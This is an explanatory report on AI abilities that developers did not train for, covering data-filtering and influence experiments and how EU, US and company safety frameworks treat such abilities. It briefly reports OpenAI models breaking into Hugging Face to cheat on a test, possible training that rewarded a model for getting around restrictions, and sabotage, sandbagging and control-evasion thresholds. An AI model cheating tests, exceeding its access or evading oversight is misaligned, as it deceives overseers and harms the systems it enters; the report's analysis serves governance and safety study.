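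A removal has to be narrow to support this kind of conclusion. If a researcher removed all computer code from the training data, the new model would probably be unable to write exploits, whether training had selected that ability or it had come along with ordinary programming. The researcher would have to remove only the text that skill at writing exploits helps to predict, such as published exploits and hacking tutorials, and leave the other code in place. In post-training, the researcher would have to remove the tasks on which the model earned reward by exploiting a flaw.

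### Training models without text on biological threats

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used the same method on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms and removed every document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42 per cent of documents from the main stage of pre-training and 9.36 per cent from a shorter final stage. They repeated some of the remaining text so that the filtered and unfiltered models trained on equal amounts.

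The target test consisted of multiple-choice questions about biology that experts consider relevant to weapons but not dangerous in itself. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent on the original test, so they dropped questions that models could guess from the options alone. In a second version, they compared the probability the model assigned to each option, without showing it the options together.

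| Test | Trained on all data | Strictest filter |
|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% |
| Threat-related biology, options not shown | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| General knowledge in 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

The filter removed most of the measurable knowledge with little loss on general tests. Three milder or mixed versions of the filter gave similar results on the target tests. One of the filtered models scored 7 points higher than the unfiltered model on a reading comprehension test, for no obvious reason, so differences of a point or two on the general tests may be chance.

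O'Brien and colleagues also checked whether the knowledge was absent or only hidden. The models with passwords that Greenblatt and colleagues built often recovered a hidden skill after training on a single example, but the filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text. For comparison, O'Brien's group applied circuit breaking, which scrambles a trained model's processing of a chosen topic, to an unfiltered model. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text soon undid the scrambling, but it did not produce the knowledge in the filtered models. Removing text therefore seems to prevent an ability from forming, so it gives better evidence of where the ability came from than suppressing it afterwards does.

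The filtered models lacked facts about biological threats but could still use those facts when given them, doing well on questions when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. The models were also small by current standards, and multiple-choice questions test only a small part of what making a weapon would require.

The method may not work as well for hacking. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small part of the data, and less well for tendencies such as rudeness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds that filtering seems more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Skill at exploiting flaws overlaps heavily with skill at repairing them, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as unsolved whether filtering can limit abilities like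 this. It also raises the question of whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless text that passes a filter. Abilities that arose this way would be by-products in the relevant sense.

### When an ability survives the removal

An ability can survive because a data filter missed something. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French although its developers trained it on English documents, some of which contained French phrases. An ordinary filter would have had to discard a whole document to remove a single phrase, so Rathi and Radford removed individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject.

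Their largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with about 7,000 times less computation. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to about 30 times less computation. Both effects grew with model size, whereas the effect on translation shrank with model size in the experiments by Briakou and colleagues. The studies used different measures, so their results don't necessarily conflict, but we can't assume that removing data would affect a large model the same way it affects a small one.

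A model may also be able to reach the same result in another way. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained one model on Wikipedia and found that it answered correctly for roughly 660 of 3,221 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. They then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both parts of one of those 660 facts, along with sentences that mentioned only one part if that part was rare, and trained a second model on the remaining text. The second model still got roughly 400 of the 660 right. It may have got some of these right by using related facts or favouring common answers. It also got some answers right that the first model had got wrong. For example, it chose Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic once Warsaw was no longer a competing answer.

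If an ability survives the thorough removal of relevant text from the training data, the model can acquire it without that text. The text may still have contributed to the ability in the original model, which may have learned the same thing in two ways.

Any such conclusion also requires a comparison model. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, excluded the genomes of some viruses from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points out that nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without the exclusion. If Evo 2 does badly on viruses, the cause could be the missing genomes or a general weakness.

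### Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

Another kind of evidence comes from testing models of different sizes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones do not. On a test of three-digit addition and similar sums, versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion weights, then improved sharply. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, even the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, did no better than chance when given one example. Its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, but PaLM, with a similar design and 540 billion weights, later did better than chance.

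Whether anyone could have predicted an ability from smaller models is a separate question from whether anyone wanted it, but people often treat emergent abilities as unintended. Wei and colleagues write that emergent tasks are also unpredictable in the sense that they are "not explicitly included in pre-training", and *Emergence* (2025), a survey covering several sciences, describes one of them as a task "for which the model was not designed". An ability can be intended but unpredicted, as when a company trains a series of models on arithmetic and is surprised when the fifth suddenly succeeds. Exploit writing in Claude Opus 5 was the reverse, since Anthropic says it avoided training for it but had good reason to expect it.

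Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argue that the suddenness usually comes from the way researchers score the test. Suppose that a sum has a five-digit answer, and a model earns a point only if every digit is correct. If p is the chance of getting each digit right, and the digits are independent, the chance of earning the point is p⁵. Five models of increasing size might then score as follows:

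| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 2 | 1% |
| 60% | 3 | 8% |
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 4.75 | 77% |

The number of correct digits rises steadily, but the share of correct answers stays near zero for the first two models and then rises sharply. On a test with 100 sums, the first model would almost certainly score zero and seem to have no ability.

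Schaeffer and colleagues tested whether the sudden jumps in GPT-3's arithmetic ability depended on how its answers were scored. The jumps disappeared when the researchers counted how many digits were wrong, and with more test items even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, more than 92 per cent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods, neither of which gives partial credit. The researchers also made abilities seem to appear suddenly in image models by choosing a suitable score.

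Their critics reply that a smooth score can be misleading too. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers. Suppose one model always puts all its probability on the first of four options, and another gives each option 25 per cent. If the correct answers are evenly spread, their average Brier scores are 1.5 and 0.75, where lower is better. The second model scores much better even though neither has learned anything about how the questions relate to the answers. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), also denies that changing the score removes the jumps, citing modular arithmetic and French–English translation as tasks where they remain.

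By late 2026 both sides had proved partly right. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, the choice of score explains some reported jumps but not all. Researchers have seen sharp changes even in continuous scores, and inside models during a single training run.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied models with 14 million to 410 million weights, using ten versions of each size that started from different random weights. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. The probability a model gave to the correct next number stayed very low for much of training and then rose abruptly. This measure can show gradual improvement, so the scoring method could not explain the jump. The timing of the jump differed between versions.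 Some of the smallest models never learned the task, while all ten versions at each of the two largest sizes did.

Baherwani and colleagues also found part of the cause. A language model's attention pattern determines which earlier words it draws on when it processes a word. The researchers copied some of these patterns from the version of a model saved just after the jump into the version saved just before it, and this recovered most of the improvement. The tasks were very simple, so sudden changes in more complex skills may have other causes.

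The shape of the curve is little help in identifying a by-product, because an ability that training rewards directly can appear suddenly and a by-product can grow smoothly. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) reports that models of the same size can split into a group that does well at a task and a group that does badly, depending only on random choices made at the start. In a removal experiment, a researcher who trains only one model with the text and one without it could therefore mistake a chance difference for an effect of the text. The drop that Shao and colleagues found is less likely to be due to chance, because it occurred for all three language pairs and in both directions of translation.

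### Tracing an output back to its training data

Training a large model again is expensive, and doing so once for every training document is out of the question. Influence methods try to estimate the result from the finished model. An influence score, as *Concept Influence* (2026) explains, represents how much a behaviour would change if a training example had counted for more or less. For a training example z and an output q that one wants to explain, the standard formula is

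influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) and ∇L(q) are the directions of weight change that raise the loss on z and on q fastest. H describes how the average loss curves around the final weights. If we ignore H, the score is high when a small training step on z would also make q more probable.

The formula assumes that training has reached a point where no small change to the model's weights would reduce the loss, which is rarely true of a language model. H is also far too large to calculate exactly, so researchers approximate it. The method estimates the effect of one example at a time, so it can miss the combined effect of many similar ones.

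Sindlinger and colleagues tested three versions of the method on models for which they knew part of the answer. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without sentences of a certain kind, and picked out cases that only the model trained with those sentences got right. They then checked what share of the ten most influential sentences were of that kind. The share was up to 86 per cent for one type of sentence beginning with "there", at most 51 per cent for certain questions and for words like "anymore", and 30 per cent for words like "himself". For facts, it was at most 35 per cent for a model trained on general text and 26 per cent for one trained on Wikipedia.

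Many of the other sentences were indirectly relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" might help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". But an ordinary keyword search found the sentences with words like "himself" perfectly, so there is much room for improvement. For facts in the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the most influential sentences mentioned only one part of the fact, such as Paris but not France. Results for larger models are also mixed. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

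The conditions were favourable because the researchers chose properties that plausibly depend on particular sentences, whereas writing an exploit probably depends on many skills from many documents. Even a perfect influence score would not fully separate selected abilities from by-products, because it measures whether training on a document strengthened the ability, not whether the ability helped to predict the document. Ordinary bug reports could strongly influence exploit writing whether that ability was selected or a by-product. If the most influential documents were mostly hacking tutorials, that would be better evidence of selection, since skill at writing exploits helps to predict such tutorials.

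*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence scores corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted training data. Different methods can also disagree about the same output. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports their claim. Influence methods are therefore most useful for suggesting which documents to remove in a retraining experiment.

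### What a developer's word is worth

Outsiders usually lack both the data and the money to run any of these experiments on the largest models, so they rely on statements like Anthropic's that it did not explicitly train Claude Mythos Preview to have its cyber capabilities. The developer is in a good position to know what it aimed for, but can easily be wrong about what the model learned from the data or which skills training rewarded. Google's researchers could truthfully have said that they had not set out to teach PaLM to translate, even though its training data contained 30 million translated pairs.

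A company's statement is evidence to the extent that the company would be less likely to make it if it were false. Suppose a company would make the statement 90 per cent of the time if it were true, and 30 per cent of the time if it were false, whether through error or dishonesty. An outsider who was 50 per cent confident that the statement was true before hearing it should become 75 per cent confident. If the company expected an audit, and so would make the statement only 5 per cent of the time if it were false, the outsider's confidence should rise to about 95 per cent.

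Companies have published too little for such checks. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had publicly mentioned filtering harmful material from their pre-training data, but none said precisely what or how much they removed, or how they measured success. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) had already argued that when training sources are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model has learned a general method or is retrieving an answer from memory.

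An auditor with access could test a company's statement in several ways. For pre-training, the auditor could search the data for exploits and attack tutorials. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, a keyword list caught about 98 per cent of the relevant documents, though around half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Most of the relevant documents were scientific papers or rewritten versions of them, so a search of forum posts and chat logs might miss more. For post-training, the auditor could read the list of tasks and a sample of the attempts that earned reward. The sample would help to test the suggestion that training accidentally rewarded Mythos Preview for getting around restrictions, which the list of tasks alone could not do. The company could also train a smaller model without the suspicious material, although the effect might differ at full size.

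### Why the experiments cannot reveal an aim

Suppose two companies train identical models on identical data, which includes a million translated sentences. One company added the sentences so that its model would learn to translate, while the other collected them by accident with the rest of the web. If both companies remove the sentences and train again, the models will lose the same amount of translation ability. Influence methods will also give the same scores for both. These experiments can show that the sentences caused the ability, but not whether a company included them on purpose.

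Evidence about aims has to come from people and records, such as plans written before training, instructions to the staff who built the tasks, and the targets that managers set. Experiments can still make some accounts of an aim hard to believe. If a company retrained a model without 10,000 tasks that reward working exploits, and the model's skill at writing exploits disappeared, the company could hardly claim that the skill came from general programming. Somebody must have built or bought those tasks. But they might have wanted a model that can prove a flaw is real so that programmers repair it, and no retraining experiment could distinguish that aim from wanting a model for attacks.

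## How do laws and company safety frameworks treat unintended abilities?

A legal rule that depends on a developer's aim has to rely on what the company wrote down or told others, because experiments on the model cannot reveal that aim. Many product laws work this way. The European Union began by regulating AI the same way, but it took a different approach to the most general models.

### From purpose to capability in the EU AI Act

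The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in 2021, classified AI systems largely by their "intended purpose", which is the use that the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials and technical documents. A program that ranks texts is high-risk if its provider sells it for sorting job applications, but not if the provider sells it for sorting recipes. The final Act keeps this approach for AI systems.

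A test based on intended use gives no clear answer for a language model, which a company may sell for no particular use. The Council of the European Union, which represents the member states' governments, tried several definitions of a "general purpose AI system". A draft from late 2021 covered systems "able to perform generally applicable functions", such as translation. By 2022 the Council had changed this to functions that the system is "intended by the provider" to perform. Under the later wording, an ability that the provider neither planned nor advertised would not count towards making a system general-purpose, however strong that ability was.

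Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues (2022), in *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems*, objected that definitions like the Council's would also cover systems built for one task, such as recognising images. They disliked the word "function" as well. It appeared 12 times in the draft law, with meanings that ranged from working as intended to the objective of a system to a person's role. They preferred "task", and their definition comes to this:

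A general-purpose AI system is one that can do many different tasks, as it stands or after somebody adapts it, including some that its developers did not deliberately train it to do.

On this account, developers train a fixed-purpose system to do tasks they have already chosen, but choose a general-purpose system's tasks after training it. This makes unintended abilities the defining feature of a legal category. The definition captures something important about language models, but it would be hard to enforce. A regulator would need to know what the developer had specifically trained the system to do, which is difficult to establish even with the training data. A company that deliberately trained a model on each of 10,000 tasks could also argue that the model was fixed-purpose, even if some of those tasks were attacks.

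The European Parliament adopted a similar definition in June 2023. But the final Act, from 2024, neither requires that the provider intended a model's abilities nor requires that some of them were unintended. Three definitions in Article 3 do most of the work:

- A *general-purpose AI model* (point 63) shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can form part of many different systems. It does not matter how the provider places it on the market.
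- *High-impact capabilities* (point 64) match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
- A *systemic risk* (point 65) is specific to high-impact capabilities and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

If Claude Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits is among the best of any model, it counts as a high-impact capability whether or not Anthropic trained for it. The weakness of point 64 is that it compares models with one another, so a model could in principle lose its "high-impact" status when better models appear, even though it is just as dangerous as before.

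The AI Act still classifies systems by purpose. Under Recital 97, a model is not a system on its own and becomes one only with further components, such as a user interface. A company that repurposes a general chatbot to rank job applicants takes on the duties of a provider of a high-risk system.

The boundary between model and system is often unclear. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed academic papers and more than 80 regulatory, technical and policy documents, and found that most legal definitions derive from those of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system referred to "human-defined objectives". Its 2023 revision, which the AI Act largely follows, refers to "explicit or implicit objectives", so a system can have an objective that no person wrote down.

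Sun and colleagues propose that a model consists of its trained weights and architecture, and that everything else belongs to the system. Harding and Sharadin drew almost the same boundary for capability tests. This boundary can determine who is responsible for a behaviour. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of an app called AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the underlying model because components of the app had brought out the behaviour.

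### The EU's list of dangerous capabilities

The AI Act's definitions do not specify which capabilities are dangerous. In July 2025 the European Commission (2025) published a Code of Practice that gives more detail. Companies sign the Code voluntarily, and those that make the most advanced models can rely on its Safety and Security chapter to comply with the Act.

In Appendix 1.3 of that chapter, the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sorts the sources of systemic risk into model capabilities, model propensities, and a third group made up of affordances and other features of a model's release and use. The capabilities include attacking computer systems, helping people acquire weapons, manipulating or deceiving people, planning over long periods, evading human oversight and automating AI research. Each capability is described as something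 a model can do, regardless of how the model gained the ability or whether the developer wanted it.

The list of *propensities* does include misalignment with human intent. That entry concerns whether a model tends to act as people want, not whether they wanted it to have a particular skill. A model that writes exploits only when asked has a listed capability but may lack that propensity. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face to cheat on a test showed both the capability and the propensity.

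The Code defines elicitation, roughly, as technical work that systematically improves a model's performance to measure the full range of what people are likely to achieve with it. A company therefore can't show that a model lacks a capability just by showing that the ordinary product fails a test. Its testers must also match the elicitation skills of the attackers in the relevant threat scenario.

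Signatories to the Code must all assess four risks: loss of control; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks that their model could create. This second requirement matters for unintended abilities because they may create risks outside the four listed.

### Definitions in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by its performance, not by its purpose. The definition covered models with at least tens of billions of weights, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performed very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. One such task was finding and exploiting software flaws automatically. A model could meet the definition even if it had safeguards against misuse.

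The order also covered any model that someone could easily modify to perform that well, so a regulator would not have had to decide whether a small amount of further training had elicited an ability or created it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The survey by Sun and colleagues covers documents published up to October 2025, so it may include definitions that are no longer in force.

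California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A foundation model must be, among other things, "designed for generality of output". This condition only concerns whether the developer designed the model to produce many kinds of output, so a developer can't escape the law by proving that it never designed the model to write exploits.

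The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must contribute in one of three ways:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight;
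- by evading the control of its developer or user.

Large developers must publish a framework that explains, among other things, the thresholds they use to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose such a risk.

This definition depends on whether a risk was *foreseeable*, regardless of whether the developer intended the ability. For example, Anthropic says it did not intend Claude Opus 5 to be able to write exploits, but that ability was foreseeable. A risk from an ability that nobody could have predicted may fall outside the definition at first, but the developer can hardly call the risk unforeseeable once a test reveals the ability.

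The clause on cyberattacks covers a model that attacks without meaningful supervision, but it does not clearly cover a criminal who closely directs a model to write an exploit and then carries out the attack themselves.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and amendments have made it similar to California's law. It requires large developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours.

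California and the EU both use training computation to decide which models to examine. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, although the provider can try to rebut this. A common rule of thumb for the amount of computation is

C ≈ 6 · N · D

where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both limits. One with 400 billion weights and the same amount of text needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's limit but below California's. Computation is easy to check and does not depend on anyone's intentions, but it doesn't measure a dangerous ability either. A small model trained on carefully chosen data could be better at biology than a much larger one.

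### How companies define their thresholds

Companies set their own capability thresholds before these laws existed. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, describes company frameworks as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the EU.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds. The version that took effect in July was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December. Two thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, one for known kinds and one for new kinds. Another covers automated research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

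The remaining threshold, for sabotage, applies to systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for independent action and subterfuge. They must also plausibly be able to commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely, if directed towards that goal "either deliberately or inadvertently". Anthropic therefore treats an accidental goal the same as a chosen one. A model could also cross this threshold without any change to its weights if the company gave it more access.

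Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) bases its "Critical Capability Levels" on the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm. Each level is the minimal set of capabilities a model would need to cause such harm. The April edition added lower "Tracked Capability Levels" for harm that is significant but not severe. Rijo (2026), in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*, counts five critical levels and two tracked ones, and reports that the April edition was still Google DeepMind's newest in late September. Google assessed its new model against both kinds of level in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

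One of Google's critical levels, "ML R&D acceleration level 1", is unusual because it depends on how people have already used a model. A model reaches this level if it *has been used* to speed up AI development, making progress substantially faster than in the past. An equally able model that nobody had used for research would not meet this definition. The next level, by contrast, applies to any model that *can* fully automate the work of any Google team trying to improve AI capabilities, at about the same cost.

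Google also considers a model's provenance when deciding whether a new version needs a full assessment. Like Harding and Sharadin, it treats the model's history as evidence about what the model can do, not as part of the definition of the capability.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds in each of its main categories. A model with "High" capability needs strong safeguards before release. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. In cybersecurity, a model reaches Critical if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them without human help.

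On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, a model it was still developing, had reached the Critical threshold for cyber capability (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It based this judgement on internal evaluations and expert assessments, and did not discuss whether it had trained Astra for cyber tasks. It tightened security and paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet the stricter requirements.

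As part of its general approach, OpenAI treats a model as dangerous when testers cannot rule out that it is. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company complies with Californian and EU rules, treats the results of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. The company has counted models as crossing a threshold without direct evidence that they had. This is sensible for unintended abilities, because a developer who did not aim for an ability has less idea how strong to expect it to be.

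All three companies also compare what people could do with and without a model, but they use different baselines. OpenAI's threshold for known biological and chemical threats assumes the tools available in 2021, while Google's misuse levels assume a world without generative AI. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with only the best AI models of 2023. A model that helps little more than a 2023 model could therefore count as a large advance on one baseline and a small one on another.

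### Abilities outside the named categories

The companies differ more in which abilities they list than in how they treat intention. For OpenAI, the table shows the categories in the *Preparedness Framework*.

| Type of ability | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Two thresholds | High and Critical | Critical and tracked levels |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research category | Critical and tracked levels |
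| Cyberattack | No threshold | High and Critical | Critical level |
| Harmful manipulation | No threshold | No category | Exploratory critical level |
| Automating AI research | One threshold | High and Critical | Two critical levels |
| Evading or undermining human control | Sabotage threshold | Research categories | Tracked level |

This helps explain why Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the company to withhold Mythos Preview. The current policy still has no threshold for cyberattacks alone. OpenAI's and Google's frameworks each have a named category that would have covered the same ability.

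Anthropic deals with dangers outside its four thresholds mainly through its Usage Policy, which sets rules for customers, and through research on AI's effects on society. For example, *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* extends these protections to new or improved ways of breaking widely used encryption. Anthropic can make such changes quickly, but an ability it handles only through the Usage Policy may not receive the same scrutiny as catastrophic risks, on which the Responsible Scaling Policy requires it to publish regular reports approved by its chief executive.

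OpenAI's procedure is more formal. An area of capability becomes a "Tracked Category" only if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what existing tools allow, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Areas that don't meet all five criteria but could contribute to severe harm can become "Research Categories", for which OpenAI develops threat scenarios and better tests. One Research Category is "sandbagging", in which a model performs differently in tests than in real conditions.

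Requiring risks to be measurable is reasonable for a system based on thresholds, since a company cannot compare a model with a threshold it cannot test. But an ability may receive less attention because testers do not yet know how to measure it. The last criterion could also exclude slow harms. If a model made people's political beliefs less accurate over ten years, the harm might be neither immediate nor impossible to remedy.

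Google says it is still looking for other areas of severe risk and will update its framework if it finds any. Its method of following foreseeable paths to harm could still miss an ability that nobody expected. In all three frameworks, an unintended ability is therefore more likely to be left out because no category covers it than because the company did not intend it.

### Laws in which purpose still counts

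Some export controls depend on what a product's makers designed it for. US regulations restrict many items only if they are "specially designed" for a controlled use. An item can meet this description if its development gave it properties "peculiarly responsible" for reaching a controlled level of performance. But a part or software may be exempt if its makers developed it for general use, with no particular product in mind. To claim this exemption, the exporter needs documents from the time of development, such as design plans, marketing plans or contracts.

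The Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among 35 countries, defines the items it controls by both purpose and capability. Equipment is "specially designed" for a missile only if it has no other function or use. The term "capable of" is much broader, and covers equipment that is suitable for a purpose even if nobody configured or modified it for that purpose. The regime's strictest controls cover complete rockets "capable of" carrying 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres, whether they were built as ballistic missiles or to launch weather satellites.

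A law controlling AI models "specially designed" to write exploits would probably exempt Mythos Preview, if Anthropic's account is right and the company's records support it. Those records would make no difference under a law controlling models "capable of" writing exploits. The Missile Technology Control Regime controls complete rockets by capability because a government that buys a satellite launcher can turn it into a weapon, whatever its makers intended. The same reasoning applies to a model whose weights somebody might steal.

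Medical device law relies much more heavily on purpose. In both the United States and the EU, a product is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical use. The EU's highest court applied this rule in 2012 in a dispute between two companies, Brain Products and BioSemi. Brain Products argued that BioSemi's equipment for recording electrical activity in the human brain needed certification as a medical device, and BioSemi replied that it did not intend the equipment for medical use. The court held that a product for investigating a process in the human body is a medical device only if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, so two identical recorders could fall under different rules.

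US regulators don't have to accept a company's stated intentions and can infer a product's intended use from its advertising, its design or the circumstances of its sale. But if a device is already approved for one use, the company's knowledge that doctors also use it for another doesn't by itself show that the company intends the second use. Under a similar rule, a developer's knowledge that criminals were using its coding model to write exploits would not by itself show that the developer intended that use.

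Classifying a device by its intended purpose makes sense in medicine because patients and doctors rely on the maker's claims. If a company sells a recorder for diagnosing epilepsy, regulators need to check that it does so reliably. A researcher who uses the same recorder to study attention does not depend on the diagnostic claim. Attackers do not rely on a developer's claims about its model, since they can try the model and see whether an exploit works.

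### The case for and against regulating by capability

The main reason to regulate by capability is that a model's danger depends on what people with access to it can do with it. Exempting one of two identical models because nobody intended its abilities would not make anyone safer. Regulators can also test for a capability, while evidence of a company's aims is mostly in the company's own files. A law based on those aims would reward developers for keeping few records and for not finding out what their models learned from the training data.

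One objection to a broad rule is that it could restrict tools defenders need, because many dangerous abilities are inseparable from useful ones. This is a reason for high thresholds and for controlled access, such as Anthropic gave defenders under Project Glasswing. It is not a reason to exempt unintended abilities, since abilities that developers train for can be just as useful to defenders.

A more serious problem is that test results depend on how hard the testers try. In AISI's cyber tests, for example, the same models could reliably complete much longer tasks when they had more tokens. A rule that required safeguards only for models that scored above a threshold would therefore give companies an incentive to test less thoroughly. The EU's elicitation requirements reduce this incentive. So does OpenAI's practice of treating a threshold as crossed unless it can rule that out, because weak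 tests make that harder to do.

Critics can also say it is unfair to treat a company whose model gained a dangerous ability by accident like one that deliberately built an attack tool. This is a good reason to consider intention when deciding on punishment, and perhaps on compensation for victims, but it doesn't justify weaker safeguards before anyone has been harmed. A law could require the same security for both models and still impose a heavier penalty on the company that built its model for attacks.

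## What should evaluators do differently when an ability was unintended?

Evaluators should usually recommend the same safeguards for a dangerous ability whether or not the developer intended it. The ability's origin is still worth recording, because some later decisions depend on it.

### Why origin does not change the hazard

*The Singapore Consensus* (2025), a set of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes the main goal of risk assessment as understanding how severe a potential harm is and how likely. For one kind of attack, the harm that a model adds is roughly

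H = N · (p₁ − p₀) · D

where N is the number of attempts, p₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the model's help, p₀ is the chance without it, and D is the average damage from a success. If there are 200 attempts, the model raises the chance of success from 2 to 12 per cent, and each success costs the victim $1 million, the model adds about $20 million of harm. Nothing in the formula refers to what the developer wanted or what training rewarded. Two models with the same ability, at the same reliability and in the hands of the same people, therefore add the same harm.

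An ability's origin can affect these quantities. A company that trains a model for attacks may advertise it to attackers, which raises N. Training on complete attacks may make the model easier for novices to use, which raises p₁. But evaluators can read the advertisements and test the model with novices, so origin is useful evidence about the hazard mainly when they have not made these checks.

In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it says it did not explicitly train for cyber tasks. A week later, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 fine-tuned for cybersecurity. Its abilities include analysing compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI also limited access, offering the model first to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

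OpenAI says that models "explicitly trained and made more permissive for cybersecurity work" need more restrictive deployment. This description combines training with permissiveness, so it doesn't show that deliberate training alone is a reason for tighter access. GPT-5.4-Cyber refuses fewer requests than the ordinary model, which would justify tighter access even if the fine-tuning had added no new skills. In the same announcement, OpenAI says that risk also depends on the user and their level of access. OpenAI used a similar arrangement in May, when *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) introduced a limited preview of a cyber version alongside the general model.

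### Decisions that do depend on origin

Knowing where an ability came from helps evaluators forecast which other models will have it. If a model finds software flaws because its developer trained it on thousands of flaw-finding tasks, a competitor's model without that training may be much worse at it. If the ability came with general programming skill, any company whose models get better at programming should expect it, even one with no interest in security. OpenAI says that steady improvements in agentic coding, in which a model works through many programming steps by itself, have direct implications for cybersecurity. It also expects future models to overtake today's best purpose-built ones.

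A forecaster can extend a trend in test scores without knowing how the ability arose. AISI does this with the length of cyber tasks that models can complete, but calls this measure an inexact predictor, because AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly and easily completes some that people find hard. A trend can also give little warning of a jump, such as the one in exploit writing between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. If evidence about the ability's origin shows that exploit writing depends on many ordinary programming skills, evaluators can measure those skills separately and may see them improve while the exploit score is still near zero.

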